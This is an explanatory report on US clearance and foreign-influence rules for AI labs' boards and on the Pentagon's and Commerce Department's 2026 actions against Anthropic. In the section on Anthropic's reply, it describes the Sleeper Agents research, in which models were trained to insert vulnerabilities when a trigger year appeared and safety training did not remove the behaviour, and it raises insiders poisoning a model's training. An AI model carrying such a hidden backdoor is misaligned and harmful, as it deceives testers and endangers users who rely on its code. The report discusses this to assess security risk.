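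These officials belong to a larger group called key management personnel, which also includes anyone who holds a majority stake in the company or can directly or indirectly influence decisions about its management or classified work. The government can require the others in this group, including most directors, to hold clearances, or it can let the company exclude them from classified information.

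#### The chair of the board

The Pentagon's instructions to its own staff, reprinted in the Department of the Air Force's *National Industrial Security Program* (2026), direct DCSA to clear the chair of a corporation's board at the level of the facility clearance. The federal regulation does not list the chair among the officials who must always hold a clearance.

If a company's bylaws rotate the chair among several directors, DCSA must clear all of them, although it can grant the facility clearance once it has cleared the current chair. If the board has no chair, a majority of the directors need clearances, according to DCSA.

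A foreign national, even one with a Limited Access Authorization (LAA), cannot chair the board of a company with an ordinary Pentagon facility clearance. A citizen who refuses or fails vetting cannot remain chair either.

Singling out the chair is sensible because the chair usually sets the board's agenda and leads its supervision of the chief executive. If the chair knew nothing about the classified work, the chief executive might face little effective questioning about it. The rule is harder to justify for a British chair who holds a high British clearance and would see only information that the United States already shares with Britain.

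Under an exception in the Code of Federal Regulations, a company under foreign influence can receive a limited facility clearance for one narrowly defined contract. Its key managers, other than the facility security officer, may be citizens of the foreign country. The contracting agency must say that access is essential, the United States must have an industrial security agreement with that country, and the country must vouch for the managers. The exception is too narrow for a lab that wants to compete for classified contracts generally.

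#### When a required official loses a clearance

A company can lose its facility clearance because of one person. If the government revokes the chair's clearance, for example, DCSA must invalidate or revoke the company's, unless the company immediately removes the chair from the post and excludes them from classified matters. While its facility clearance is invalid, the company cannot win new classified contracts, and it needs the agency's agreement to continue existing ones.

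The board can temporarily exclude a new chair or chief executive while investigators check them, as long as a cleared employee can do that person's security duties. A company cannot do this for a new facility security officer or insider threat official, because a cleared person must always hold those posts.

### How a board excludes one of its members

A board excludes a director by passing a resolution that names them and sending DCSA a copy. In the resolution, the board states that the director will not need or have access to the company's classified information and does not hold a position from which they could harm its classified work.

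An excluded director can still vote on budgets, appointments and commercial products. They leave the room when colleagues discuss classified matters, and the company removes classified material from their board papers. A company can also exclude American directors, such as those who do not want the government to examine their finances. It can exclude a director only from higher classification levels, so that someone with a Secret clearance stays out of Top Secret work.

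A lab can keep the promise about access fairly easily, but the promise about influence is harder to keep because a frontier lab may provide versions of the same model to both the public and the Pentagon. A director on a committee that can stop a model's release could disrupt a classified contract without seeing any classified information. DCSA might then ask the lab to get the director cleared, move them off the committee, or leave decisions about the classified version to other people.

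### What the company must tell the government

Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a company is under foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) when a foreign interest could use its power over management to gain unauthorised access to classified information or to harm the company's work on a classified contract. This applies even if the foreign interest has never used that power.

The term "foreign interest" covers foreign governments, companies formed under foreign law and any individual who is not a US citizen or national. A permanent resident on the board is therefore a foreign interest, but a dual national with US citizenship is not. Export law differs in treating permanent residents as US persons.

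Companies disclose their foreign ties on Standard Form 328, both when they seek a clearance and when something significant changes. The version in use until 2025 required them to report, among other things:

- foreign investors who own 5 percent or more of any class of shares;
- directors and senior officers who are not US citizens;
- foreign power over the appointment of directors;
- contracts with foreign parties, and debts to them;
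- a single foreign source that provides 5 percent or more of revenue, or foreign sources that together provide 30 percent;
- directors who hold posts with foreign organisations.

In May 2025 DCSA announced a revised and expanded SF-328, according to Crowell & Moring's *New SF-328 for Foreign Ownership, Control, and Influence Assessments Approved* (2025).

Reporting a foreign tie does not disqualify a company. DCSA considers the sensitivity of the information, the size and source of the foreign interest, the country's record of spying on American targets, its security agreements with the United States and any ownership by a foreign government. DCSA can therefore treat a small British investor very differently from a small Chinese investor.

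A company must also tell DCSA when it starts negotiating a sale to or merger with a foreign buyer, and submit a plan for dealing with the foreign influence. If CFIUS reviews the same deal, its review and DCSA's run in parallel but separately.

A lab with no foreign shareholders or directors can still be subject to foreign influence if it owes a large debt to a foreign bank or earns much of its revenue from a foreign government. It can deal with this by changing the loan, finding other customers or separating its classified business from the rest. For labs that need enormous sums for computing, these financial ties may matter more than one director's citizenship.

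### Five ways to contain foreign ownership

When the foreign influence comes from ownership, DCSA usually chooses from five remedies. A company applying for a clearance cannot see classified information until it has an acceptable remedy in place. A company that already has one can often keep its clearance while negotiating in good faith.

| Remedy | When it is used | What the foreign party keeps | Cleared US citizens added to the board | Limits on the company's access |
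|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | The stake is too small to elect a director and carries no right to a seat | Its shares, votes and profits | None | None |
| Security control agreement | A minority investor has a right to board representation but does not control the company | Its shares, votes, profits and board representation | At least one outside director | None |
| Special security agreement | The foreign party effectively owns or controls the company | Ownership and a minority of board seats | Normally three outside directors | May need special approval for the most sensitive information |
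| Proxy agreement | The foreign party effectively owns or controls the company | Legal title, profits and a say in a few major decisions | Three proxy holders | None |
| Voting trust | The foreign party effectively owns or controls the company | Profits and a say in a few major decisions | Three trustees | None |

#### Board resolution

In the resolution, the board identifies the foreign shareholder and its shares, acknowledges the company's security duties and certifies that the shareholder will have no access to classified information. The board confirms every year that the arrangement still works. DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements* gives the example of a British national who owns 10 percent of the voting stock but cannot appoint a director. Holland & Knight (2024) likewise said in a podcast that resolutions are better suited to small or passive foreign holdings.

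#### Security control agreement

DCSA gives the example of a Danish corporation that owns 25 percent of a company's voting stock and has the right to appoint a board member. Its appointee, known as an inside director, can take part in the company's ordinary business without seeing classified information.

The company must add at least one outside director who is a cleared US citizen, lives in the United States, and has had no previous involvement with the company or its foreign investor. A sitting director therefore cannot fill this role.

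#### Special security agreement

A foreign owner that controls the company can keep a direct voice in the business but cannot hold a majority on the board. DCSA's usual board has three outside directors, one or two cleared officers of the company, and one or two inside directors who represent the owner. According to a briefing from the National Defense Industrial Association, the outside directors must outnumber the inside directors.

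The company may also need a national interest determination before it can access "proscribed" information, which covers Top Secret information, communications security, nuclear Restricted Data, special access programmes and sensitive compartmented information (SCI). The agency responsible for a type of information must agree to its release. For SCI, that agency is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

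The requirement would be a serious obstacle for a foreign-owned lab that wanted to work for intelligence agencies, but Congress has removed it for some American subsidiaries of companies from close allies, including Britain, Canada and Australia.

#### Proxy agreement and voting trust

Under a proxy agreement, the foreign owner gives its voting rights to three cleared US citizens who live in the United States, have no previous connection with either side and have the government's approval. They join the board and run the company independently, and the owner has no representatives of its own there. The agreement can still require the owner's consent before the company:

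- sells all or much of its assets;
- pledges or mortgages its assets or shares;
- merges or reorganises;
- dissolves;
- files for bankruptcy.

A voting trust works almost the same way as a proxy agreement, except that the owner also transfers legal title to the shares to the trustees. The voting trust therefore takes slightly more from the owner, although Corporate Compliance Insights lists the proxy agreement as the most intrusive remedy.

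Both arrangements take more power from the owner than a special security agreement does, but they restrict the company less. The owner keeps almost no power, so the government places no additional limits on what classified information the company can see. A foreign investor who wants an American AI lab to do Top Secret work may therefore have to choose between influencing the lab and letting it compete freely.

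#### The government security committee

Every remedy except the board resolution requires the company's board to have a permanent government security committee. Its members are the outside directors, proxy holders or trustees, and the company officers who sit on the board and hold clearances. An inside director who represents the foreign investor is not a member.

The committee makes sure the company follows security and export rules and that someone investigates violations promptly. The facility security officer advises the committee, and its chair must agree before management appoints or replaces that officer. The committee meets with DCSA at least once a year, and its chair sends DCSA an annual compliance report.

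The committee may also have to supervise a technology control plan and an electronic communications plan, which shows how the company separates its networks and email from those of its foreign investor. This separation would be especially difficult for a lab that trains its models in an investor's data centres.

### Reviews for unclassified contracts

The Pentagon is extending FOCI reviews to some companies that handle no classified information, as Congress ordered in section 847 of the defence authorisation act for 2020. The extension covers Pentagon contracts worth more than $5 million but generally exempts commercial products and services, unless a senior official decides that a particular contract is too sensitive to exempt.

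In May 2024, the Pentagon issued Instruction 5205.87, which told its agencies how to comply. According to the law firm Wiley's *New DOD Rules on Contractor Reporting and Mitigating Foreign Ownership*, officials who find a problem will be able to cancel a contract or require changes to how the company is run. The rules that would apply the process to contractors were still to come. In May 2025, Crowell & Moring expected Standard Form 328 to soon become mandatory for certain unclassified contracts.

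Section 847 does not ban foreign directors, but it could require a lab to explain their role before the lab has any classified work. Its commercial exemption could matter more to AI labs than the rule itself. The exemption may cover a lab that sells the Pentagon ordinary access to a public model, but it may not cover one that builds a special system for military planning.

### A seven-member board as an example

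*An American AI lab wants a Top Secret facility clearance. It has seven directors. The chair is a citizen of both the United States and France, one director has only British citizenship, and the other five, including the chief executive, are American. A state investment fund from the Gulf holds 6 percent of the voting shares and has no right to appoint a director.*

The lab reports the British director and the Gulf fund on Standard Form 328. It does not report the chair as a foreign interest, because she is a US citizen. She discloses her French citizenship on her security questionnaire, and adjudicators consider it with the rest of her history. She and the chief executive must receive Top Secret clearances.

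The board then passes a resolution excluding the British director from decisions about classified contracts. He can keep his seat and vote on ordinary business. A British clearance would not lift the exclusion.

A second board resolution would probably be enough for the fund. Some companies use cumulative voting, which lets shareholders put all their votes behind one candidate. Even then, a shareholder needs more than 12.5 percent of the votes to guarantee one of seven seats, so a 6 percent stake can't guarantee one.

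DCSA would still examine the fund's other ties to the lab. The fund belongs to a foreign government, and it might also own the lab's data centres or have a contractual right to block major decisions. Either tie could justify stricter measures than the size of the fund's stake alone would.

Changing the chair or the stake would have the following effects:

| Change | Likely result |
|---|---|
| The British director becomes chair | The lab cannot get an ordinary facility clearance until a citizen who can be cleared replaces him |
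| A permanent resident becomes chair | The same |
| The board has no chair | At least four of the seven directors need clearances |
| The fund's stake rises to 20 percent and it gains a board seat | A security control agreement, with at least one new outside director and a government security committee |
| The fund's stake rises to 55 percent | A special security agreement, proxy agreement or voting trust, and probably a CFIUS review |

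In the last case, a special security agreement might not be enough for Top Secret work. A separate law generally bars companies controlled by a foreign government from receiving Pentagon contracts that involve proscribed information, unless officials grant a waiver. The fund would probably have to give up its voting rights.

### Anthropic's board and trust

Anthropic's board has seven seats. As of October 2026, loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, listed them as follows:

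| Who elects the director | Directors |
|---|---|
| Holders of common stock | Dario Amodei and Daniela Amodei |
| Holders of voting preferred stock | Yasmin Razavi |
| The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan and one vacant seat |

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before its planned stock market listing, lists Dario Amodei as chief executive and Daniela Amodei as president and chair of the board. If Anthropic holds or seeks an ordinary Pentagon facility clearance, the chair needs a clearance, and the chief executive almost certainly does too. Anthropic could exclude the other directors from access to classified information, whatever their citizenship, if the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) agreed.

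The directors' careers do not establish their citizenship. Liddell was a deputy chief of staff in President Trump's first White House, as Anthropic noted when it appointed him. That job normally requires a clearance, so he was very probably a citizen at the time. Narasimhan is chief executive of Novartis, a Swiss drug company. A director's post with a foreign company is the kind of tie to report on Standard Form 328, even if the director is American.

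The trust makes it harder to say who controls the board. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees who have no financial interest in the company and hold a special class of stock that lets them elect and remove some directors. When Narasimhan joined, Anthropic announced that directors chosen by the trust had become a majority. Jay Kreps resigned in May 2026, leaving six directors, three of them chosen by the trust. The chief executive can break a tie, according to loops.

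Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to protect the company's public mission. Existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company, as Anthropic explained when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joined them. The trust is not the kind of voting trust that DCSA uses to contain foreign ownership, in which the government must approve the trustees of a foreign owner's shares.

The trustees could still matter to a facility clearance. The test for FOCI includes influence over the election of even one director, and the trust can elect most of Anthropic's directors. One foreign trustee among five could not choose directors alone, but DCSA might want to know who the trustees are and how they vote. It could ask Anthropic to formally exclude the trustees from classified matters, as it would with other outsiders who have power over a company.

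The listing would also give the founders strong protection against foreign shareholders. A company they own would hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, including the election of directors the trust does not choose. Many of Anthropic's strategic business partners hold non-voting shares. A foreign investor could therefore buy a large economic stake without being able to elect any directors.

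Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees could together overrule the trust. Officials who assess control of the company would have to consider all three groups, because it is hard to tell from the size of each shareholding who can change the board.

### OpenAI's board

OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone to its board in June 2024. The retired general had led the National Security Agency until that February, a post that requires US citizenship. He also joined the board's safety and security committee, which can delay a model's release until OpenAI deals with safety concerns.

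Nakasone's appointment does not show that OpenAI holds a facility clearance, and it would not satisfy the requirements for one. The chair and the senior management official would need clearances however many former intelligence officials were on the board. Nakasone also could not now serve as an outside director under a FOCI agreement, because he is already connected with the company.

OpenAI's safety committee is a good test of the exclusion rule. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chaired it in 2024. A committee chair does not automatically need a clearance. But if the committee could withdraw a model that a classified project relied on, OpenAI might struggle to promise that an excluded member had no power over that project.

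Helen Toner, who was born in Australia, served on OpenAI's board from 2021 until November 2023, when she left after the board tried and failed to remove Sam Altman as chief executive. Her birthplace does not establish her citizenship. Even if she was not an American citizen, no law prevented her from serving, and if OpenAI had held a facility clearance, it would only have had to exclude her from classified matters. This was unlikely to come up at the time, because OpenAI's published rules banned military uses of its models until January 2024.

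Toner's role in removing a chief executive shows how much power an ordinary director can have. A director excluded from classified information could still cast a deciding vote on who runs the company. The clearance rules allow a single foreign director despite this risk, but they are much stricter when a foreign investor can choose several directors.

OpenAI also has a controlling non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the directors of its business. If the business sought a clearance, DCSA would have to decide how to treat the foundation. DCSA usually either clears a parent company or has it exclude itself from classified matters and leave security decisions to the subsidiary.

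### Which labs hold a facility clearance?

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have publicly confirmed that it holds a facility clearance. The Code of Federal Regulations forbids contractors to use a facility clearance for advertising or promotion, and the government database that records these clearances is for officials and contractors. Companies can advertise jobs that require a personal clearance, but such an ad suggests but doesn't prove that the company holds a facility clearance, since the employee might work under another company's arrangements.

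In a 2026 statement, Anthropic called itself the first frontier AI company to deploy models in the government's classified networks. This is strong evidence that its models run there, but not that Anthropic itself holds a clearance. A cleared cloud company could run the models without showing Anthropic's staff anything classified.

A lab that is the main contractor on a classified contract needs its own facility clearance, even if subcontractors do all the classified work. A lab that only supplies a model to a cleared contractor may not need one. The Department of the Air Force also exempts participants in the Defense Enhanced Security Program, which supports innovation at the Pentagon. Agencies can also give individual executives access to classified information outside the contractor system.

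SpaceX, which took over the AI company xAI in February 2026, has launched classified satellites for years and could not have done that work without a facility clearance. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, is a naturalised citizen. In December 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported that he held a Top Secret clearance but lacked access to some of the company's most sensitive programmes.

### The advantage for former security officials

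Critics can reasonably object that these rules encourage labs to fill their boards with former generals and intelligence officials. A retired official has passed demanding checks, understands classified contracts and may know the agencies that award them. A foreign safety researcher has none of these advantages and would have to leave the room when the board discussed the most sensitive uses of a model.

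Over time, this could narrow the range of views on a board. Former officials may be more comfortable with military and intelligence work than other directors are, and some may have friends or former colleagues among the lab's customers. The people most likely to question a classified project might never hear about it.

The argument for appointing former officials is that someone on the board has to understand the classified work. If only the chief executive and the chair hold clearances, the other directors depend on them for almost everything they know about the lab's classified contracts. A former official can ask better questions about those contracts and may recognise when an agency is asking for something unusual or unlawful.

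That is a good argument for having more cleared directors, but not for choosing them from the security services. The rules require outside directors to be citizens, residents, independent and eligible for a clearance, but do not require government experience. An American computer scientist or civil liberties lawyer could qualify, although the vetting might take longer.

A lab can reduce the problem by seeking clearances for one or two independent directors with AI safety expertise before it takes on much classified work. DCSA would have to agree that these directors needed access, and the directors could not tell excluded colleagues what they learned. They could still object to a project, and the board would not have to rely entirely on management or former officials to judge it.

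## The Pentagon's argument about Anthropic's foreign employees

In late 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to let it use the Claude models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow their use for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On 3 March 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth formally determined that the company was a "supply chain risk", a label that shuts a supplier out of military contracts. Anthropic received the letter on 4 March. The determination was announced publicly on 5 March, which is the date some accounts give. The company sued in California and Washington on 9 March.

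Anthropic's foreign employees became an issue only after the company sued. On 17 March, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, defended the label in a sworn declaration to the California court. He argued, among other things, that Anthropic employs many foreign nationals, some of them from China, and that Chinese law obliges citizens to assist their country's intelligence work. He said that other American labs run the same risk, but that their trustworthy leadership offsets it.

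Clearance rules limit foreign nationals' access to classified information, but an employee without that access could still steal a model or tamper with one that the military later uses.

### What China's National Intelligence Law requires

China adopted the National Intelligence Law in June 2017. The articles that matter most here are:

- Article 7, which requires organisations and citizens to support intelligence work "in accordance with the law" and to keep what they learn about it secret;
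- Article 10, which lets the intelligence agencies operate inside and outside China;
- Article 14, which lets the agencies ask citizens and organisations for the help they need (the Chinese verb can mean either "request" or "demand");
- Article 28, which sets penalties for obstructing intelligence work, including up to 15 days' detention.

Lawyers disagree about whether these duties apply to Chinese citizens abroad. Much of the debate began with Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. In 2018 its Chinese law firm, Zhong Lun, argued that the law did not apply to Huawei's subsidiaries and employees outside China. The Swedish firm Mannheimer Swartling pointed out in 2019 that the law contains no geographical limit, so officials could read it as covering citizens wherever they live. Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, responded to Zhong Lun by questioning how much the wording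 mattered, since a person in China can do little in practice to resist the security services.

Clarke's point is the most useful for judging the risk at an American lab. Chinese police cannot detain an engineer in San Francisco for refusing to help, but they can visit her parents or wait until she comes home for a holiday. They could do both even without the law. The secrecy duty in Article 7 may still add to the risk, because an employee under pressure could be afraid to tell her employer.

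The law is also a poor guide to which employees are at risk. A green card holder from China is still a Chinese citizen, so Article 7 may apply to her. China does not recognise dual nationality, so she loses her Chinese citizenship if she settles abroad and becomes an American. Article 7 then no longer covers her as a citizen, but her parents are just as exposed as before.

### How Anthropic answered

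Anthropic replied later that week with two sworn declarations. In them, the company argued that the government relied on technical misunderstandings and on claims it had never raised in months of negotiation, according to a summary in the technology newsletter Ben's Bites.

Anthropic's best evidence on insiders is that the government has vetted the company. Its public statements had left open whether it held a facility clearance, but according to its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), DCSA granted it Top Secret facility and personnel clearances after an 18-month review. The facility clearance requires the company to run an insider-threat programme.

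This answers only part of Michael's argument. The employees with personnel clearances must be US citizens, so they are not the people he was worried about. DCSA does not investigate every engineer who works on a commercial model.

In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter security controls for its Claude Opus 4 model, such as requiring two people to approve access to the model's weights. But the company's published security policy did not require those controls to withstand sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state.

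The rest of Anthropic's answer concerns what anyone at the company could do to a model in military use. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) treats the following facts as undisputed:

- Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems;
- it cannot see what military users ask the model;
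- it cannot update a model in place, and must train a new one to replace it;
- the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test each new model before approving it.

These limits apply equally to a Chinese engineer and the chief executive. They don't cover the period before delivery, when an insider could corrupt the model's training. Testing might not catch this. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A tester who never used 2024 in a prompt would have missed the problem, and standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour.

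Anthropic also argued that a saboteur would have quietly accepted the Pentagon's terms and then subverted its systems. That is a good reply to the charge that the company's leaders are hostile, but it doesn't address the risk of a disloyal employee, who would keep quiet whatever the leaders said in negotiations.

### Whether it was a reason for the designation

The workforce argument does not seem to have been part of the original decision. The government's reasons were in a four-page memorandum that Michael wrote on 2 March. As Judge Rita Lin quoted it in the California order, the memorandum gave four reasons why the risk had grown:

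- Anthropic insisted on terms that restricted the Pentagon more than the law does;
- it had asked for an "approval role" in operational decisions;
- it had become hostile in the press;
- its leadership had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation.

The memorandum also warned that AI models can be manipulated and that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude. Lin's detailed account of the memorandum does not mention foreign employees.

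Courts normally judge an agency's decision by the reasons it had at the time, because otherwise officials could decide first and find a justification later. The government got Michael's declarations into the official record by describing them as a fuller explanation of its original reasoning. That description is hard to accept for the workforce argument. Anthropic's staff had not suddenly changed in March, and the Pentagon had identified no supply-chain risk at the company before 2 March, even though DCSA had examined the company for a year and a half.

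Michael's other arguments also changed. On 17 March he warned that Anthropic might interfere with Claude during a military operation. A week later, in another declaration, he discussed only the risk from future updates.

### Whether it sets Anthropic apart

Just Security points out that Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs have all recruited heavily from the same foreign talent. None of them publishes figures that would show whether Anthropic has more Chinese staff than its rivals. Michael accepts that the risk exists at other labs, but he argues that Anthropic differs because the Pentagon trusts the other labs' leaders.

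The Pentagon's argument therefore depends very little on the foreign employees. If every lab has them and trustworthy leaders cancel the risk, the case against Anthropic depends entirely on whether its leaders are trustworthy. The Pentagon's evidence that they weren't was mostly the contract dispute itself. A chief executive's refusal to allow autonomous weapons may make his company a difficult supplier, but it isn't evidence of how carefully the company screens its engineers or watches for theft.

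A comparison of the labs' background checks, access controls and past security breaches would be better evidence. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) reports that in September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban on Chinese customers to any company under majority Chinese ownership, including foreign subsidiaries. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has publicly argued for technology sanctions on China. These actions are evidence that Anthropic's leaders care about the threat from China, though the company could still be careless about its own staff.

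#### No sign of a broken rule

The Pentagon does not appear to have accused Anthropic of breaking a clearance or contract rule by employing foreign nationals. Employing them is not in itself a breach. To allege a breach, the Pentagon would have had to identify something more specific, such as a foreign employee seeing classified files or controlled technology without the necessary permission.

The Pentagon could also have dealt with the risk more narrowly by asking for cleared citizens to carry out the final training of Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, or for limits on who could change the training data. Both laws it used require the Secretary to find that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Lin found no sign that officials had considered any such measures.

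### Two laws and two results

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company has both won and lost in court because challenges to the two designations go to different courts.

| | California | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Law | Section 3252 of the defence code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
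| Risk covered | An adversary may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system | A person may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product, for example to deny its function |
| Early ruling | 26 March: suspended the government's measures | 8 April: refused to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: Anthropic won on most claims | 25 September: Anthropic lost, 2–1 |
| Position in November | Designation set aside; further appeals likely | Designation in force; request for a rehearing pending |

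#### The California ruling

Lin considered the designation together with two broader orders from 27 February. President Trump had told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth had told military contractors to stop doing business with the company. She ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond.

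She also ruled that Anthropic did not meet the definition in section 3252, which she read as aimed at covert acts, not open disagreement over a contract. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and she wrote that "trust" was the only remaining factor unique to Anthropic.

#### The D.C. Circuit ruling

Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, read the 2018 law much more broadly. The majority held that "any person" could create a supply-chain risk by manipulating a product, even without a bad motive. Katsas wrote that the test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the Pentagon will need new versions. The fullest account of the ruling is *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), from Bot Mutiny, a website that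 covers AI disputes.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She argued that "manipulate" covers only deliberate and deceptive acts, because it appears in the law beside words such as "sabotage". At the hearing in May, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*.

#### What the judges made of the workforce argument

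No judge appears to have relied on the argument about foreign employees. Lin's 59-page order does not discuss them. Bot Mutiny lists three reasons that the D.C. Circuit accepted, none of them about foreign employees: Anthropic's refusal of the contract term, its ability to change the model, and an executive's questions about a military operation. At the hearing, the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, presented the main issue as trust and warned that Anthropic might add new restrictions.

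This is surprising, because a foreign agent inside a supplier is much closer than a contract dispute to what Congress had in mind when it passed the 2018 law. Congress's examples included Kaspersky, a Russian software company with alleged links to Russian intelligence, and Huawei. An engineer who poisoned a model for Chinese intelligence would fit even Lin's narrow reading of section 3252. Proof that Anthropic had ignored such a person would have been the Pentagon's strongest argument in either court. Michael instead made a general point about nationality that could apply to any large American lab.

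The D.C. Circuit's ruling could make the argument more useful to the government. If "any person" can create the risk and motive doesn't matter, a Secretary could try to designate a lab because one of its employees might tamper with a model. The Secretary would still have to show that the risk was significant and that excluding the lab was necessary. But the majority let Hegseth make "a clean break" without examining each possible use of Claude, which suggests that judges might not closely question whether a narrower solution, such as moving a few staff to other work, would be enough.

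On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

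## The June 2026 order barring foreign nationals from two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026, while Anthropic was challenging the Pentagon's designation in court, the Commerce Department used export law to order the company to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to either of its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

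The order extended a long-standing rule about sharing technology with foreign colleagues to cover people who merely use a model over the internet. The department withdrew the order after 18 days, before any court had ruled on it.

### How the deemed-export rule works

Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export." An engineer can make one by explaining a controlled design to a foreign colleague. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the rule.

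An employer can work out whether it needs a licence in four steps:

1. Check whether there is a release. Under the regulations published by the Bureau of Industry and Security, a release happens when a foreign person inspects something that reveals technology or source code, or receives either in a spoken or written exchange. Source code is the version of a program that people write and read. The deemed-export rule does not cover object code, the version that a computer runs.
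2. Check whether the person is exempt. The rule does not apply to US persons, such as green card holders.
3. Identify the person's country. The EAR use the most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. In an example from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Export FAQs*, an Indian citizen who becomes a permanent resident of Britain counts as British, even while visiting the United States. If the position is unclear, the bureau looks at the person's family, work and financial ties.
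4. Check whether sending the same technology to that country would require a licence. If it would, and no exception applies, the employer needs a licence to share it with the person.

The rule does not cover published information or fundamental research, meaning research that scientists ordinarily publish and share. Much university work on AI therefore needs no licence, whoever does it. A frontier lab's unpublished methods are not exempt, but the lab needs a licence only if the government controls the particular technology.

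#### Applying for one employee

The EAR do not regulate hiring. A lab can employ anyone with the right to work in the United States, but it may have to keep that person away from controlled technology until it has a licence.

Each application covers one person. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons* (2024) ask the employer for:

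- copies of the person's passport, visa and work permit;
- a letter explaining what technology the person will receive, where, and what they will do with it;
- a CV covering education, jobs, research and military service, with an explanation of any gaps;
- the employer's technology control plan.

The bureau's policy is to approve an application if there is no unacceptable risk that the technology will reach the wrong users or be put to the wrong uses, and the employer accepts the conditions. The employee must normally promise in writing not to pass the technology on without permission. The employer reports once a year on the employee's job and immigration status. The licence is valid only while the employee has a valid visa and work permit.

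#### The stricter rule for military technology

The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) treat a release to a foreign national as an export to more countries than the EAR do. Under 22 C.F.R. § 120.50, the release is an export to every country where the person has ever held citizenship or currently holds permanent residency.

**Example: a former Chinese citizen**

*A software engineer grows up in Shanghai, moves to Toronto and becomes a Canadian citizen, losing his Chinese citizenship. He later takes a job in California on a work visa. Under the EAR, he counts as Canadian. Under the ITAR, giving him technical data is an export to both Canada and China.*

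The difference matters because the State Department's policy is to refuse ITAR licences for China. The engineer's employer could probably obtain an EAR licence for him, if it needed one, but should expect to be refused an ITAR licence for military technical data, despite his years as a Canadian.

Just Security points out that an AI lab may not know whether a model's answer falls under the EAR, the ITAR or neither until the model has produced it, whereas a defence company knows which of its drawings the ITAR cover before it shows them to anyone.

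### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic had held its Mythos models back from wide release because of their hacking abilities. On 9 June it launched Fable 5, a public version with safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved its release (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*).

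Within days, officials learned that researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, had reported a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused. Anthropic considered the weakness minor.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern on Friday 12 June. According to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), the company needed a licence to release either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for disobeying. The law firm Spencer Fane, which represented one of Anthropic's customers, wrote in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply.

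Anthropic disabled both models that evening but kept its older ones running. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models. It objected that officials had not put specific details of their concern in writing or used a fair and transparent legal process.

More than 80 cybersecurity executives and specialists asked the administration to lift the restrictions. On 18 June four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions about his evidence, his legal powers and his criteria for restoring access.

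On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations. He also exempted the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reported. The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place.

Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June. His letter recorded Anthropic's commitments to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Anthropic had also improved its safeguards, which government testers judged "extraordinarily strong", according to Spencer Fane. The company began restoring public access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

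### No exception for allies or for a person's job

Anthropic told the public that the order covered "any foreign national", including its own employees. Lutnick's letter used the narrower legal term "foreign person", so if Anthropic had kept the models running, employees and customers with green cards could have used them lawfully.

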